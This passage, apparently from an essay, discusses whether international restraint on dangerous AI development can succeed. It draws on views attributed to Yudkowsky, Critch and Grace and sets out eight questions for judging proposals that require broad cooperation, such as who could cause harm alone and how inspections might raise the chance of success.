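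Yudkowsky partly accepted Critch's point. He thought that some leaders of the top AI companies would rather coordinate than destroy the world, and he encouraged others to work with them. But he was pessimistic about what would happen later, once many more people could build the technology. Even so, he said it would be better for the world to end a year later than immediately, which is an argument for trying to cooperate even if lasting success is very unlikely.

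More optimism isn't always better, however. In Grace's game, a player who wrongly trusts the other loses 10, whereas each player loses 6 if both build. Confident speeches also don't help inspectors find a hidden laboratory. The best way to make people more optimistic is to give them good reasons, such as successful test inspections or a small agreement that everyone has kept. An analyst who thinks a ban has a 2% chance of success should still say so, but also explain how much of that pessimism comes from technical obstacles and how much from expecting others not to try.

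### Questions to ask about a proposal

Someone evaluating a proposal that is said to need everyone's cooperation should ask:

1. Who could cause the harm without help, both now and in ten years? Everyone else can stay out of the agreement without endangering it.
2. How much would the proposal still achieve if one of those actors broke the rules? If the answer is most of it, the proposal doesn't really need everyone.
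3. Could a smaller group stop the others, for example by controlling a scarce material? If so, the estimate should depend mainly on that group, and on how long its control will last.
4. How long does the restraint have to last, and what will people do with the time? A 20-year halt while researchers finish a vaccine is much easier to justify than one with no plan for ending it.
5. What is the most likely kind of failure? A weaker agreement may still be useful, but an agreement that restrains only the careful may be worse than nothing.
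6. What would people lose if the proposal succeeded, including protection from other dangers?
7. Do the estimates for the alternatives include the work of getting people to adopt them? A defence that nobody uses removes no risk.
8. What would raise the chance of success, and how much would it cost? If better inspections could raise it from 2% to 7%, it may be worth funding those before deciding whether to support the ban.
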